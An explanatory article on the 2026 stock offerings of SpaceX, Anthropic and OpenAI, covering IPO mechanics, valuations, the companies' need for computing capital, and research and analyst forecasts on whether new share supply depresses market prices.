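# The SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI stock offerings of 2026 and the competition for investors' money

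## Who were the three companies, and why did they seek public money in the same year?

In June 2026 three American companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, which is called an initial public offering (IPO). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, was days from its IPO when the month began. By the end of the second week, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had sent draft papers to the US securities regulator. By early December SpaceX and Anthropic had completed the two largest IPOs on record, and OpenAI had postponed its own until 2027.

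Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted on 2 June that each of the three companies might go public that year at a valuation above $1 trillion, which no company had ever done in the United States. Commentators asked whether investors had enough money for all three, and whether shares in the companies that develop AI would end Big Tech's hold on AI investing. Until then, most investors had bought into AI through the listed Big Tech companies Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

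### The companies

SpaceX, founded in 2002, is the oldest of the three. It became a large AI developer only on 2 February 2026, when it took over xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot and owns the social network X. Some SpaceX investors objected that the deal was a bailout and that Musk controlled both sides of it, according to ABC News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026), an Associated Press story. The same story put SpaceX's value at $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after the merger.

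SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, according to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The rocket business lost $0.7 billion and the AI business lost $6.4 billion, leaving an operating loss of $2.6 billion on revenue of $18.7 billion. These figures include xAI, which the filing treats as part of SpaceX for earlier years too. Without the AI business, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion.

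Former leaders of OpenAI formed Anthropic in 2021. It sells mainly to businesses, and by May 2026 its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February (Quartz, 2026) to $965 billion in late May, based on the price investors paid then.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk among its founders. Musk left in 2018, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, left in 2020, so the people about to seek money from the same investors knew each other well. Musk had also recently lost a lawsuit against OpenAI. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and revenue of $2 billion a month.

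### How an IPO works

An American company that wants to go public registers the share sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, which sets out the company's finances, its risks, the terms of the sale and its plans for the money. The company may first send the SEC a draft to review out of public view. The public does not learn the price or number of shares from this confidential filing, and the company can still cancel the sale.

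The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires a company that files confidentially to publish its prospectus and earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. The law firm WSGR noted that the SEC kept this rule when it later loosened the procedure. SpaceX filed publicly on 20 May and waited the minimum 15 days to begin its roadshow, the round of presentations in which managers and bankers pitch the shares to investors. The roadshow opened on 4 June, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

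During the roadshow, the underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell the offering, ask their clients how many shares they would like and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for individuals, describes the pricing that follows as a negotiation between parties with different interests. The company wants a high price because it raises more money. The banks earn a percentage of the proceeds, so they want a high price too, but they also have to please the clients who buy the shares and hope the price will jump on the first day. The SEC's staff take no part in the negotiation. They check whether the prospectus discloses what it should and give no opinion on whether the shares are worth buying.

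Most large companies publish a price range and narrow it as orders come in. SpaceX instead named a single price of $135 a share at the start of June, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B*. It confirmed that price on Thursday 11 June, the day the SEC cleared the registration, and trading began on the Nasdaq on Friday 12 June. Buyers in the offering pay SpaceX, while anyone who buys later pays another investor. The later buyers paid more, since the shares closed their first day at $160.95, according to the Space Foundation (2026).

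Usually only a small part of the company can be traded on that first day. Founders, employees and early backers typically sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the offering. The SEC gives 180 days as the usual term, though Cohen Milstein (2026), a law firm that represents shareholders, described SpaceX's lock-up as departing from usual practice. The shares that investors can trade freely are called the float. When the float is small and many people want the stock, the price can rise steeply. It can fall again when a lock-up ends and many more shares reach the market.

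The banks also receive an over-allotment option, which lets them sell extra shares at the offering price, usually up to 15% more. They normally sell these shares at the outset, before they have them. If the price then rises, they buy the shares they owe from the company at the offering price. If it falls, they buy them in the market instead, which supports the price. SpaceX's banks had 30 days to buy up to 83.3 million extra shares and bought them all within days, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

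### Money raised and valuation

News stories about these offerings often report both the money raised and the valuation. The money raised is what investors pay for the shares sold in the offering. The valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the great majority that are not being sold.

SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion. After the sale there would be about 13.08 billion shares of both classes, worth $1.77 trillion at that price. The float on the first day was therefore about 4.2% of the company, and the over-allotment option lifted it to about 4.9%.

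The larger valuation counts 13.08 billion shares, including 1.3 billion that Musk can vote but has not yet earned. He earns most of these only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The rest depend on data centers away from Earth. Without these shares, the valuation drops to about $1.59 trillion, but the amount investors had to find is still $75 billion before the over-allotment option.

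The $3.6 trillion in the headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) is the sum of the three companies' valuations, not the amount of money they would raise. If all three had sold the same 4.2% stake at those valuations, they would have raised about $152 billion in total. That is roughly twice SpaceX's record sale, but a twenty-fourth of the headline figure.

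### Where each company stood in mid-June

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $1.77 trillion (IPO, June) | $965 billion (private round, May) | $852 billion (private round, March) |
| Money raised at that valuation | $75 billion | $65 billion | $122 billion |
| Money raised as a share of valuation | 4.2% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Position on 12 June 2026 | First day of trading | Confidential filing made on 1 June | Confidential filing announced on 8 June |

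Anthropic (2026) announced on Monday 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a stock offering that day, four days after announcing the $65 billion round. It had not set a price or a number of shares, and it said the filing gave it the option to go public, depending on market conditions.

The date of OpenAI's filing is less certain than most reports suggest. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, reported the filing on 8 June. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), dated the same day, says only that the company had "recently submitted" its draft, so it may have filed some days earlier. OpenAI said it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to leak. It had not decided when to list, and it added that "it may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out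 as a private company. Four days before the announcement, a story carried by ABC News reported that OpenAI was planning an IPO as soon as the autumn. By late October, an updated version, Associated Press' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026), reported that the IPO was planned for the following year.

### What the money was for

All three companies needed capital mainly to pay for chips, data centers and the electricity to run them. Training a large AI model takes a great deal of computing power, and so does answering questions from hundreds of millions of users. A company has to secure this computing power before it earns revenue from it.

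This is clearest for SpaceX, because by June it was the only one of the three with a public prospectus. In 2025 it spent $20.7 billion on equipment and buildings, including $12.7 billion for AI. In the first three months of 2026 it spent another $10.1 billion, including $7.7 billion for AI, while its operations brought in $1.0 billion of cash. Its cash fell from $24.7 billion to $15.9 billion that quarter, even though financing brought in $7.1 billion. SpaceX therefore had to raise more money or slow its spending. It listed AI computing first among the uses of the IPO proceeds, ahead of rockets and satellites.

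Listing also let SpaceX pay with shares that had a market price, which it could not easily do as a private company. In April it had acquired an option to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, for $60 billion. If it used the option after the IPO, it would pay in stock.

Anthropic and OpenAI had not published comparable accounts, but their announcements suggest that they also needed money for computing. Anthropic (2026) listed more computing capacity, safety research and new products among the purposes of its May funding round. It had just signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity and with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five. By comparison, SpaceX reported that its whole AI business was drawing about one gigawatt in March. OpenAI (2026) called lasting access to computing its strategic advantage when it closed its funding round.

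### Why private investors were no longer enough

All three companies had raised vast sums privately before they turned to the stock market. The best-known argument that this could not go on is The Economist's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic fuel mega IPO ambitions*, from December 2025. Private assets under management had grown by about 10% a year from 2012 to 2021, then stalled at just over $20 trillion. The institutions that invest in venture capital funds were asking for some of their money back before they put in more. A handful of investors supplied each giant funding round, so every new round forced them to stake more on one company. The public stock market was worth about $130 trillion and spread the risk over far more people.

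The argument soon proved only half right, because private money had not run out. By the magazine's count, the three companies had raised nearly $120 billion in their entire histories. Within six months, OpenAI alone announced a round of $122 billion and Anthropic announced one of $65 billion. Of these sums, $35 billion of OpenAI's was conditional and $15 billion of Anthropic's consisted of earlier commitments, but the remaining $137 billion was still more than the three had raised in all the years before.

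The private money appears to have come largely from a small group of investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each. Those three companies accounted for $110 billion, or 90% of the round. OpenAI also sold shares to individuals through banks for the first time, raising a little over $3 billion. Anthropic's round was broader, with about 30 named investors, but a dozen or so of them, including Amazon, Sequoia, Fidelity and the Singaporean state investor Temasek, also backed OpenAI. The two rivals were to a large extent drawing on the same investors, who could not keep doubling their stakes every few months.

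OpenAI's funding round also gave it a direct reason to list. Amazon would owe $35 billion of the round only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone.

Public equity was also the cheapest source of cash available to these companies, particularly while interest rates were rising, Michael Field, chief equity analyst at Morningstar, told the Associated Press. Unlike shareholders, lenders want interest every year, which is awkward for a company that is losing money. SpaceX raised its $75 billion by selling about 4% of itself, while OpenAI had sold about 14% to raise $122 billion. The comparison is rough, since these are different businesses and investors priced them months apart, but it shows that a company with a high enough valuation can raise a lot of money by selling a small stake. This is a reason to sell while investors are enthusiastic. The Economist warned, however, that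 stock market investors are harder to please, especially about losses.

### A race between rivals who did business with each other

The need for capital explains why each company might list at some point, and rivalry partly explains why all three moved within weeks of each other. When Anthropic filed, Constellation Research's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* argued that capital was limited, that SpaceX would probably go first, and that the third company to list would be in a poor position to raise money. On this view, a company should list before its rival does, even if it is not quite ready, because investors will not yet have filled their portfolios with AI.

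That argument is reasonable, but companies also tend to go public when others do, because a successful IPO makes investors more willing to buy into the next one. A later seller could benefit from that, and could also see how the market priced its rivals before setting its own price. OpenAI's statement discussed trade-offs and gave no date, which suggests that avoiding third place was not its main concern. A confidential filing is an easy way to keep open the options of going early or waiting.

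Anthropic was also a customer of its rival SpaceX. In May 2026 it agreed to rent computing power at Colossus and Colossus II, the data centers SpaceX had acquired with xAI. The agreements covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion.

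At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $15 billion a year, close to a third of the revenue Anthropic was then earning and 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. The contract gave SpaceX's loss-making AI business a major customer in the same month that SpaceX published its prospectus. Most of the $45 billion is not guaranteed, because after the first three months either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. At signing, SpaceX could count on only about six months of fees, or $7.5 billion at most.

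The contract meant that SpaceX stood to benefit from Anthropic's fundraising even as the two companies competed for investors' money. Some of what investors gave Anthropic would go to SpaceX as rent, and SpaceX would need to raise that much less elsewhere. But if Anthropic had trouble raising money, one of SpaceX's largest sources of income would be at risk.

### Who asked whether there was enough money

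On 9 June, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the news outlet Semafor wrote that the question for Wall Street was "Is there enough money for all of them?" It was also concerned about what economists call crowding out: the three companies might take so much that smaller companies going public after them would find investors short of cash or have to accept a worse price. Semafor cited the chief executive of Databricks, a data software company valued at $134 billion, who had told Bloomberg that "This is a terrible year to go public". It suggested watching the market for US government bonds on the night SpaceX set its price, because $75 billion is enough to visibly affect the market for whatever investors sell to pay for the shares. In May, Mitchell Green, a technology investor at Lead Edge Capital, had told Semafor that SpaceX was an incredible company but that one had to wonder where the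 $75 billion would come from.

The Week's *Who will win the AI IPO race between SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI?* made a milder claim, that the companies were "competing for investor cash" and that the outcome could decide who wins the AI era. The article is mostly a digest of other publications, and the phrase about commanding "the deepest pool of capital", for instance, comes from the Financial Times. Several commentators it quotes worried less about the supply of money than about whether the companies deserved it. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg doubted that business customers would adopt AI fast enough to raise OpenAI's revenue from about $25 billion to its target of $280 billion by 2030, and Beatrice Nolan of Fortune wanted to know how quickly OpenAI was burning cash.

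Semafor and The Week made different points. Sellers can compete even when the market has plenty of money for all of them, just as the owners of three houses on one street can compete on price and all find buyers. For Semafor's worry to come true, there would have to be too little money in total, or other sellers would have to suffer. Google was also seeking money. Axios had pointed out a week before Semafor's article that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion, which is more than SpaceX was seeking.

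The financial news site Benzinga took up the question about Big Tech, which concerns where investors put their money more than how much of it there is. Until June 2026, people who wanted to invest in AI through the stock market mostly bought Nvidia or Microsoft, whose results also depend on video games and office software. Anthropic and OpenAI would be pure-play AI stocks, meaning shares in companies whose business is almost entirely AI. SpaceX does not fit that description well because it also has rockets and satellites. Big Tech already owned part of Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon had invested in both, and Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in OpenAI.

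## What would it mean for the stock market to run out of money?

A share sale does not use money up, though people who worry about three giant offerings tend to picture investors' money as a pool that the sellers could drain. When buyers paid SpaceX $75 billion in June, the cash moved from their accounts to the company's. SpaceX could keep it in a bank or in short-term government debt until it had bills to pay, then use it to pay chip makers, builders, power companies and employees. Some of the people who earn that money save part of it, and some of their savings go back into stocks. If a chip maker spends its profit on buying back its own shares, the money returns to stock investors more directly. In some offerings existing shareholders sell too, and they also have to spend the cash or put it somewhere.

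The sale changed the mix of investors' holdings. As a group, they ended up with $75 billion less in cash and bonds and $75 billion more in stock. A buyer may have paid by selling Microsoft shares, but somebody else bought those shares, and at the end of the chain someone gave up cash or bonds to hold more stock.

The limit is how much stock people are willing to hold at today's prices. If they do not want more, prices fall until enough of them do. A company that dislikes the lower price can shrink or postpone its offering, but every share that reaches the market ends up with an owner. If the stock market "ran out of money", trading would therefore continue as usual at lower prices, and the important question is how far prices would fall.

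### How far prices have to fall

Economists sum this up in the price multiplier, which is how many per cent stock prices move when net demand or supply changes by 1% of the market's value. For new shares:

fall in prices (%) ≈ price multiplier × new shares as a % of the market's value

In the textbook view, the multiplier is close to zero. A share is worth the profits its owner can expect, discounted for time and risk, and another company's IPO does not change a supermarket chain's profits. If the supermarket's shares dip below their worth, investors who notice will buy them until the price recovers. *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?* (Braun and Larrain, 2009) quotes the economist Myron Scholes, who wrote in 1972 that when a company issues new securities "there should be no effect on the market price". Scholes assumed that the new securities were a small addition to everything investors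 already held. Standard models allow a slight effect for the market as a whole, with a multiplier of 0.05 to 0.1.

Gabaix and Koijen (2023), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, put the multiplier at about 5, which is 50 to 100 times as high. They call this the inelastic markets hypothesis because, in their account, investors change their holdings very little when prices change. Most economists did not expect this. Before the paper came out, Gabaix and Koijen asked 192 people on Twitter and 102 people connected with an online finance seminar how the value of the US stock market would change if a fund sold $1 billion of bonds and bought US stocks with the money. The median answer in both groups was that it would not change.

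Their explanation starts with the rules that large investors follow. Many funds promise to keep a fixed share of their money in stocks, say 80%, and a pure stock fund promises 100%. When prices fall, a pure stock fund cannot buy more because it has no bonds to sell, and a fund with an 80% rule can buy only a little. Households behave similarly. Gabaix and Koijen cite a study of American retirement savers who held about 79% in stocks on average and still held 76% at the end of 2008, during the crash. Hedge funds are free to buy when prices fall, but they own less than 5% of the market, and securities dealers own less than 0.5%. In the 2008 crisis, hedge funds sold.

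Gabaix and Koijen illustrate the result with a single fund that owns the whole stock market, 80 shares at $1 each, plus $20 in bonds. The fund must keep 80% of its assets in stocks. If an investor adds $1, the fund ends up with $21 in bonds, so it must hold four times as much, $84, in stocks. There are still only 80 shares, so the price has to rise to $1.05. The extra demand for stock was only 80 cents, or 1% of the market, but prices rose by 5%. In general, the multiplier for such a fund is 1 divided by the fraction it keeps out of stocks, here 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

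The same arithmetic works in reverse for an IPO. Suppose a company sells the fund 0.8 of a new share, which adds 1% to the supply. The fund sells bonds to pay for it, and with fewer bonds, its rule allows it to hold less in stocks. It can hold all 80.8 shares only if the price drops to about 95 cents. At that price, the fund pays 76 cents for the new stock and loses almost $4 on its old stock.

The example leaves out what the company does with the 76 cents. Suppose it spends the money and the people it pays put all of it into the fund. The fund again has $20 in bonds and $80 in stocks. The $80 is spread over 80.8 shares, which makes each worth about 99 cents, so prices have fallen by 1% and the multiplier is 1 instead of 5. In reality, only some of the money would come back, and it would take time.

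Investors don't rush to buy after a 5% or 10% fall partly because the reward is small if the fall is permanent. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that a lasting 10% price change alters investors' expected return by only about 0.3 percentage points a year, and few pension boards would rewrite their rules for a difference that small.

### How solid is the estimate of 5?

To estimate the multiplier, Gabaix and Koijen needed purchases and sales unrelated to economic news, because good news makes people buy stocks and also makes the stocks worth more. They used the Federal Reserve's quarterly figures on each investor group's holdings from 1993 to 2018, and removed the part of each group's trading that moved with economic growth or other influences common to all groups. What remained was trading specific to one group, such as insurers selling stocks to pay claims after a hurricane. These trades do not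 cancel out in the total because a few groups are so large. Gabaix and Koijen added them up, weighted by each group's size, and compared the sum with stock returns in the same quarter.

They estimated multipliers between 4.7 and 5.9, depending on which common influences they removed. The margins of error are wide enough that values from a little over 2 to about 8 would fit the data. The effect showed no sign of fading over the next year, but the uncertainty grows too quickly with time to conclude much about the long run. Other whole-market estimates in their literature survey are mostly lower: 1.5 to 2.3 from dividend payments in the United States, 2.2 from pension funds in Chile and 2.6 to 6.5 from restrictions on IPOs in China.

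Later work has raised doubts about the method. Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, argue that part of the underlying theory may not determine the answer when researchers do not know how strongly each group reacts to common influences, as is usually the case. They add that existing versions of the method rely on a large number of investor groups, while this data set has twelve. Using a method that works for small numbers, however, they too found evidence consistent with very inelastic demand. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) reanalyses the same data, letting each group respond differently to prices, and estimates an elasticity of −0.05, compared with Gabaix and Koijen's −0.2. Taken at face value, that would mean a multiplier of 20. These re-estimates support the claim that the multiplier is large but suggest that its size is not known precisely.

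Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, approached the question using the theory of how individual orders move prices. That theory predicts a multiplier on the order of 1 for a single company's stock, higher for volatile stocks and lower for heavily traded ones. This matches the single-stock studies that Gabaix and Koijen collected, most of which found multipliers around 1. The multiplier for the whole market should be higher, because investors can swap one stock for another more easily than they can swap stocks for bonds.

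A deeper objection is that such estimates may not measure how investors respond to prices. Van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, point out that investors can resell a stock, so their demand today depends partly on the price they expect tomorrow. They imagine the Federal Reserve promising to hold an asset's price 1% higher for a year. On the day of the announcement, investors have no reason to sell, because they can also resell at the higher price, and a researcher would conclude that they do not care about prices. Yet the same investors would sell heavily in the week when the support ended. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* notes a related problem, that a change in supply also changes the risks of owning the asset. In its simulated market, the standard method picks up only about 40% of investors' true response.

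Other researchers doubt that the usual data can settle the question. Haddad, He and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Asset Pricing*, argue that comparing stocks with one another cannot show how a whole market responds, and that measuring this response requires several independent sources of change over time. Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026), in *A Trilemma for Asset Demand Estimation*, go further, arguing that even perfectly random changes in supply would not reveal investors' underlying demand without extra assumptions.

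These criticisms are serious, but they do not justify returning to the textbook multiplier of 0.05. Van Binsbergen and colleagues calculate that a permanent purchase or sale can plausibly have a multiplier of around 2 or more, even when investors are free to trade as they like. New shares are a nearly permanent addition to supply. Gabaix and Koijen write that their hypothesis "remains just that: a hypothesis". A range of 1 to 5 seems fair to work with, but there is little evidence for a more exact figure.

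### What happened after earlier share sales

A more direct approach is to look at what prices did after companies sold a lot of stock. Baker and Wurgler (2000), in *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*, collected the value of all new stocks and bonds that US companies issued each year from 1927 to 1996. Stocks made up 21% of the total in a typical year. In the quarter of years when their share was lowest, below 14%, the stock market gained an average of 14% over the following year. In the quarter when their share was highest, above 27%, the market lost an average of 6%. Counting every company equally, whatever its size, widens the gap to a gain of 27% versus a loss of 8%.

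In Baker and Wurgler's view, managers sell stock when the market is overpriced, and prices later fall because they were too high, not because of the new shares. Their measure is also poorly suited to capturing the effect of supply, because it compares stock sales with bond sales and rises when bond sales fall, even if companies sell no more stock than usual. Yet it predicted returns somewhat better than the amount of stock sold, which ought to be the better predictor if supply were the cause.

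Pástor and Veronesi (2005), in *Rational IPO Waves*, explain the pattern without assuming that shares are overpriced. In their model, the owners of a private company choose when to list, and they wait for good conditions. Many list at once when investors become willing to accept lower returns, when expected profits rise, or when the future profits of new companies become more uncertain, which in this model makes their shares more valuable. If investors require lower returns, for example, share prices jump right away, companies list to take advantage of the higher prices, and returns are modest afterwards because investors have agreed to accept less. The IPOs come after the rise and before the poor returns, but they cause neither. Pástor and Veronesi also found this sequence in the data.

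A weak market after a wave of IPOs could have any of three explanations. The new shares may have pushed prices down, managers may have sold when prices were due to fall anyway, or investors may have accepted lower returns. As long as companies choose when to sell, we can't tell from the weak market alone which explanation is right. Share sales whose timing the sellers did not choose would be better evidence. The Chinese estimate of 2.6 to 6.5 comes closer to that, although a government may well restrict IPOs because the market is already weak.

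Braun and Larrain got around part of the problem in a study of 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets. They compared stocks within the same market in the same month, so that market-wide rises and falls affected both sides of the comparison. They expected a new stock to hurt similar stocks most, because investors can buy it instead, so they sorted stocks by how closely they had moved with the new one. In the month of the IPO, the least similar stocks beat the most similar by about 0.7%, and the change was permanent. The gap was wider when the IPO was large for its market and when foreign investors had less access, as one would expect if supply was the reason. An IPO may also carry news about similar companies. If that news hurts the most similar stocks most, this method cannot separate its effect from that of supply.

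Braun and Larrain studied emerging markets because a single IPO is normally too small to have a visible effect in a large market, though they thought a wave of IPOs could have the same effect there. For 2026, their result suggests looking first at other technology and AI stocks. It is less informative about the market as a whole. In the standard model of risk and return that they start from, a newly listed company lowers overall prices only if its shares swing more than the market does, and a steadier company would raise them.

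### Three ways to count the new shares

Putting numbers on the worry about 2026 requires deciding what counts as new supply. The calculations here assume that all US stocks are worth $70 trillion, a round figure that is a little over half of the $130 trillion The Economist gave for public stock markets in late 2025. Using $65 trillion or $75 trillion instead would change the results by less than a tenth.

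The smallest total is the money the companies raise. If all three sold as small a stake as SpaceX did, they would raise $152 billion, or about $175 billion with the over-allotment options, so $200 billion is a generous round figure. A larger total is the float a year later, once lock-ups have ended, which would be roughly $1 trillion if it is about a quarter of each company. The largest is the combined valuation, which would be about $4 trillion after a modest rise from June's $3.6 trillion.

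| What counts as new supply | Amount | Share of a $70 trillion market | Fall in prices at a multiplier of 1 | Fall in prices at a multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $200 billion | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Float after a year | $1 trillion | 1.4% | 1.4% | 7.1% |
| Total value listed | $4 trillion | 5.7% | 5.7% | 29% |

Among people who think that supply matters, most of the disagreement comes from what they count as supply. The largest count is 20 times the smallest, while the multipliers in the table differ by a factor of 5. With a multiplier of 5, a count of $200 billion implies a fall of 1.4%, which is an ordinary bad day, and a count of $4 trillion implies a fall of 29%, which is a crash. If people agree on the $200 billion but use different multipliers from the table, their predictions differ by only about one percentage point. Under the textbook multiplier, the count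 matters little, since even $4 trillion would lower prices by no more than 0.6%.

The 29% figure deserves little trust. Gabaix and Koijen derived their formula for small changes, and 5.7% of the market is not small. More importantly, founders, employees and early backers already owned most of these shares and do not need to buy them again. Braun and Larrain's model does count a newly listed company at its full value, but they assume that the IPO brings new wealth into the economy. That assumption fits poorly with companies that investors had owned and valued for years.

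The $1 trillion is harder to dismiss, because owners who can sell may do so. Whether that lowers the market depends on what they do with the money. An employee who sells SpaceX shares and buys an index fund puts downward pressure on SpaceX's price but doesn't change total demand for stocks. If the employee buys a house instead, and the seller keeps the money in the bank, other investors have to hold more stock. Pension funds may also sell some stock if the listed shares they receive from their venture funds put them above their limit for stocks. The $1 trillion is therefore an upper bound, and sales would approach it over many months.

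The money raised is therefore the best starting point. Gabaix and Koijen also count the value of new shares, but they subtract the value of shares that companies buy back, so even $200 billion is too high if other companies are buying back stock at the same time. The $200 billion is also modest by historical standards. New stock issues of all kinds came to 2.3% of the market's value in 1993, a record year in dollars at the time, and 11.6% in 1929, according to Baker and Wurgler. In a $70 trillion market, those percentages would be $1.6 trillion and $8.1 trillion. Those totals cover every issuer in the country, though, while the $200 billion would come from three companies in a single line of business.

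Any fall in prices can begin before the new shares arrive, because investors who expect the shares to lower prices have a reason to sell beforehand. With the values that Gabaix and Koijen use for the US market, about 86% of the effect of a foreseen change in supply is already in prices a year ahead, and over 99% a week ahead. The Economist was writing about these three offerings six months before the first of them, so the market's move on the first day of trading is a poor measure of their effect.

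## What did analysts expect the new shares to do to the market?

Most of the analysts who published forecasts around SpaceX's IPO in June 2026 expected the stock market to absorb all three offerings. They mainly looked at how much money the companies would raise. The more pessimistic forecasters looked at the shares insiders could sell later, or took heavy share sales as a sign that stocks were already too expensive. GMO, a Boston investment firm, made the most pessimistic forecast, expecting returns 24 percentage points below normal in a single year.

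### The case for calm

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expected companies to issue about $600 billion of stock in 2026, including IPOs, which is less than 1% of the US market's value, according to Cambridge Associates' *Do Mega-IPOs … Mark a Changing Relationship Between Public and Private Markets?* Cambridge Associates, which advises endowments and other large investors, concluded that the market should cope "without major dislocation". However, it thought the giant offerings might crowd out smaller ones for a while, because investors have limited attention and appetite for risk.

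A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished after SpaceX's IPO gave a higher Goldman estimate of $1.1 trillion for IPOs and share sales by listed companies combined. Goldman was probably counting more kinds of share sale, because the $85 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, had just raised is too little to explain the whole difference. Goldman also expected companies to buy back $1.3 trillion of their own stock. Net equity issuance, which is new shares sold minus shares that companies buy back or retire through takeovers, would then be about −$200 billion even before counting takeovers, or −0.3% of a $70 trillion market. The newsletter publisher Altimetry reported that Goldman expected the net supply of US stock to be roughly flat in 2026, after shrinking every year since 2003.

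Goldman was less relaxed about 2027. In a note dated 29 May, strategists led by Ben Snider looked at earlier large IPOs that had begun with a float below 10%. They found that the float had typically grown to about 46% a year later, Wittenstein and Ren (2026) reported in *AI's mega stock deals raise specter of more shares than buyers*. The strategists therefore expected roughly $1 trillion of new supply by 2027, on top of any shares that companies sold directly. That estimate is cautious, since 46% of the three companies' expected $4 trillion value would be $1.8 trillion. Goldman may have assumed lower valuations, or floats that were still growing.

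Market strategist Ed Yardeni counted only the money the three offerings would raise, which he put at about $200 billion in Yardeni QuickTakes' *Is There Enough IPO Money On Planet Earth To Fund SpaceX?* He compared this with the $232 billion that IPOs had raised in the 12 months to April and the more than $450 billion they had raised in 2021. The three companies might be worth $4 trillion to $5 trillion together, but with floats as small as SpaceX's, very little of that would reach the market at first.

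Yardeni's comparison depends heavily on which IPOs one counts. Stockopedia's *Market IPO launchpad can accomodate 5 SpaceXes* puts the 2021 record at only $119 billion and the 1999 peak at $65 billion. On that count, the three companies would raise more than all IPOs did in any earlier year. Yardeni also expected individuals to buy eagerly, since 62% of American adults already owned stock. But he noted that stocks made up a record 47.1% of households' financial assets at the end of 2025, which could equally mean that households had little room for more.

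Deutsche Bank found that the median market return during waves of share sales over the past three decades was about 8% over three months and more than 20% over twelve, according to Ma (2026), in *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now*. The main exception was the 2008 financial crisis, when companies sold stock because they badly needed capital. Jim Reid, an analyst at the bank, wrote that "causality usually runs from strong markets to issuance", which agrees with Pástor and Veronesi's model of IPO waves.

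These returns are less reassuring than they look. A wave lasts only as long as companies can sell stock at good prices, so waves identified in hindsight will mostly be times when prices were rising. The wave of 2026 was also well under way by June. Deutsche Bank's figures show quarterly US issuance rising from $30 billion in early 2023 to about $120 billion. If the bank measured its 12-month returns from the start of each wave, that period ended in 2024 for the current one.

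According to the column in Advisor Perspectives, Deutsche Bank warned that waves of share offerings would be "eventually followed by weaker equity returns", although they can run for a long time. It also estimated that the largest IPOs alone could lower the US market by about 1%. That estimate corresponds to $200 billion of new shares at a price multiplier of 3.5, meaning that each dollar of new shares lowers the market's total value by $3.50. The academic evidence supports multipliers between 1 and 5.

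Xavier Gabaix estimated a similar effect. He applied his multiplier of 5 to the same $200 billion and calculated that the market would lose about $1 trillion, or 1.4% of its value, according to 金融界's *1929年和2000年的一幕重演？* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance site. He added that the effect might be neutral if all the money came from outside the stock market, for example from bonds or foreign investors.

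### Heavy share sales as a warning

Jonas Goltermann of the research firm Capital Economics was more worried by the history of share sales. Gross issuance, which does not subtract buybacks, surged in 1999, 2007 and 2021, and each time a bear market followed, usually defined as a fall of at least 20%. He thought it reasonable to assume that 2026 would resemble those years. In a note that Ma quoted, he added that net issuance by nonfinancial US companies had already turned positive in the first quarter, before SpaceX or Alphabet sold any stock.

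The Federal Reserve's figure for that quarter was an annual rate of $205.1 billion, according to International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's IPOs Undermine a Pillar of The Stock Market?* (2026). That figure excludes the financial sector, which Goldman expected to account for much of the year's buybacks, so it does not necessarily contradict Goldman's flat forecast.

Goltermann and Deutsche Bank can both be right about the past, because stocks can gain 20% during a wave of share issuance and lose more than that afterward. They disagreed about how much longer this wave would last. Goltermann thought the AI boom "may be approaching its final innings", though he acknowledged that profits were strong and valuations looked less stretched than at earlier peaks. He also cited only three years, all from booms that ended badly, so his examples cannot show how often heavy issuance did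 no harm.

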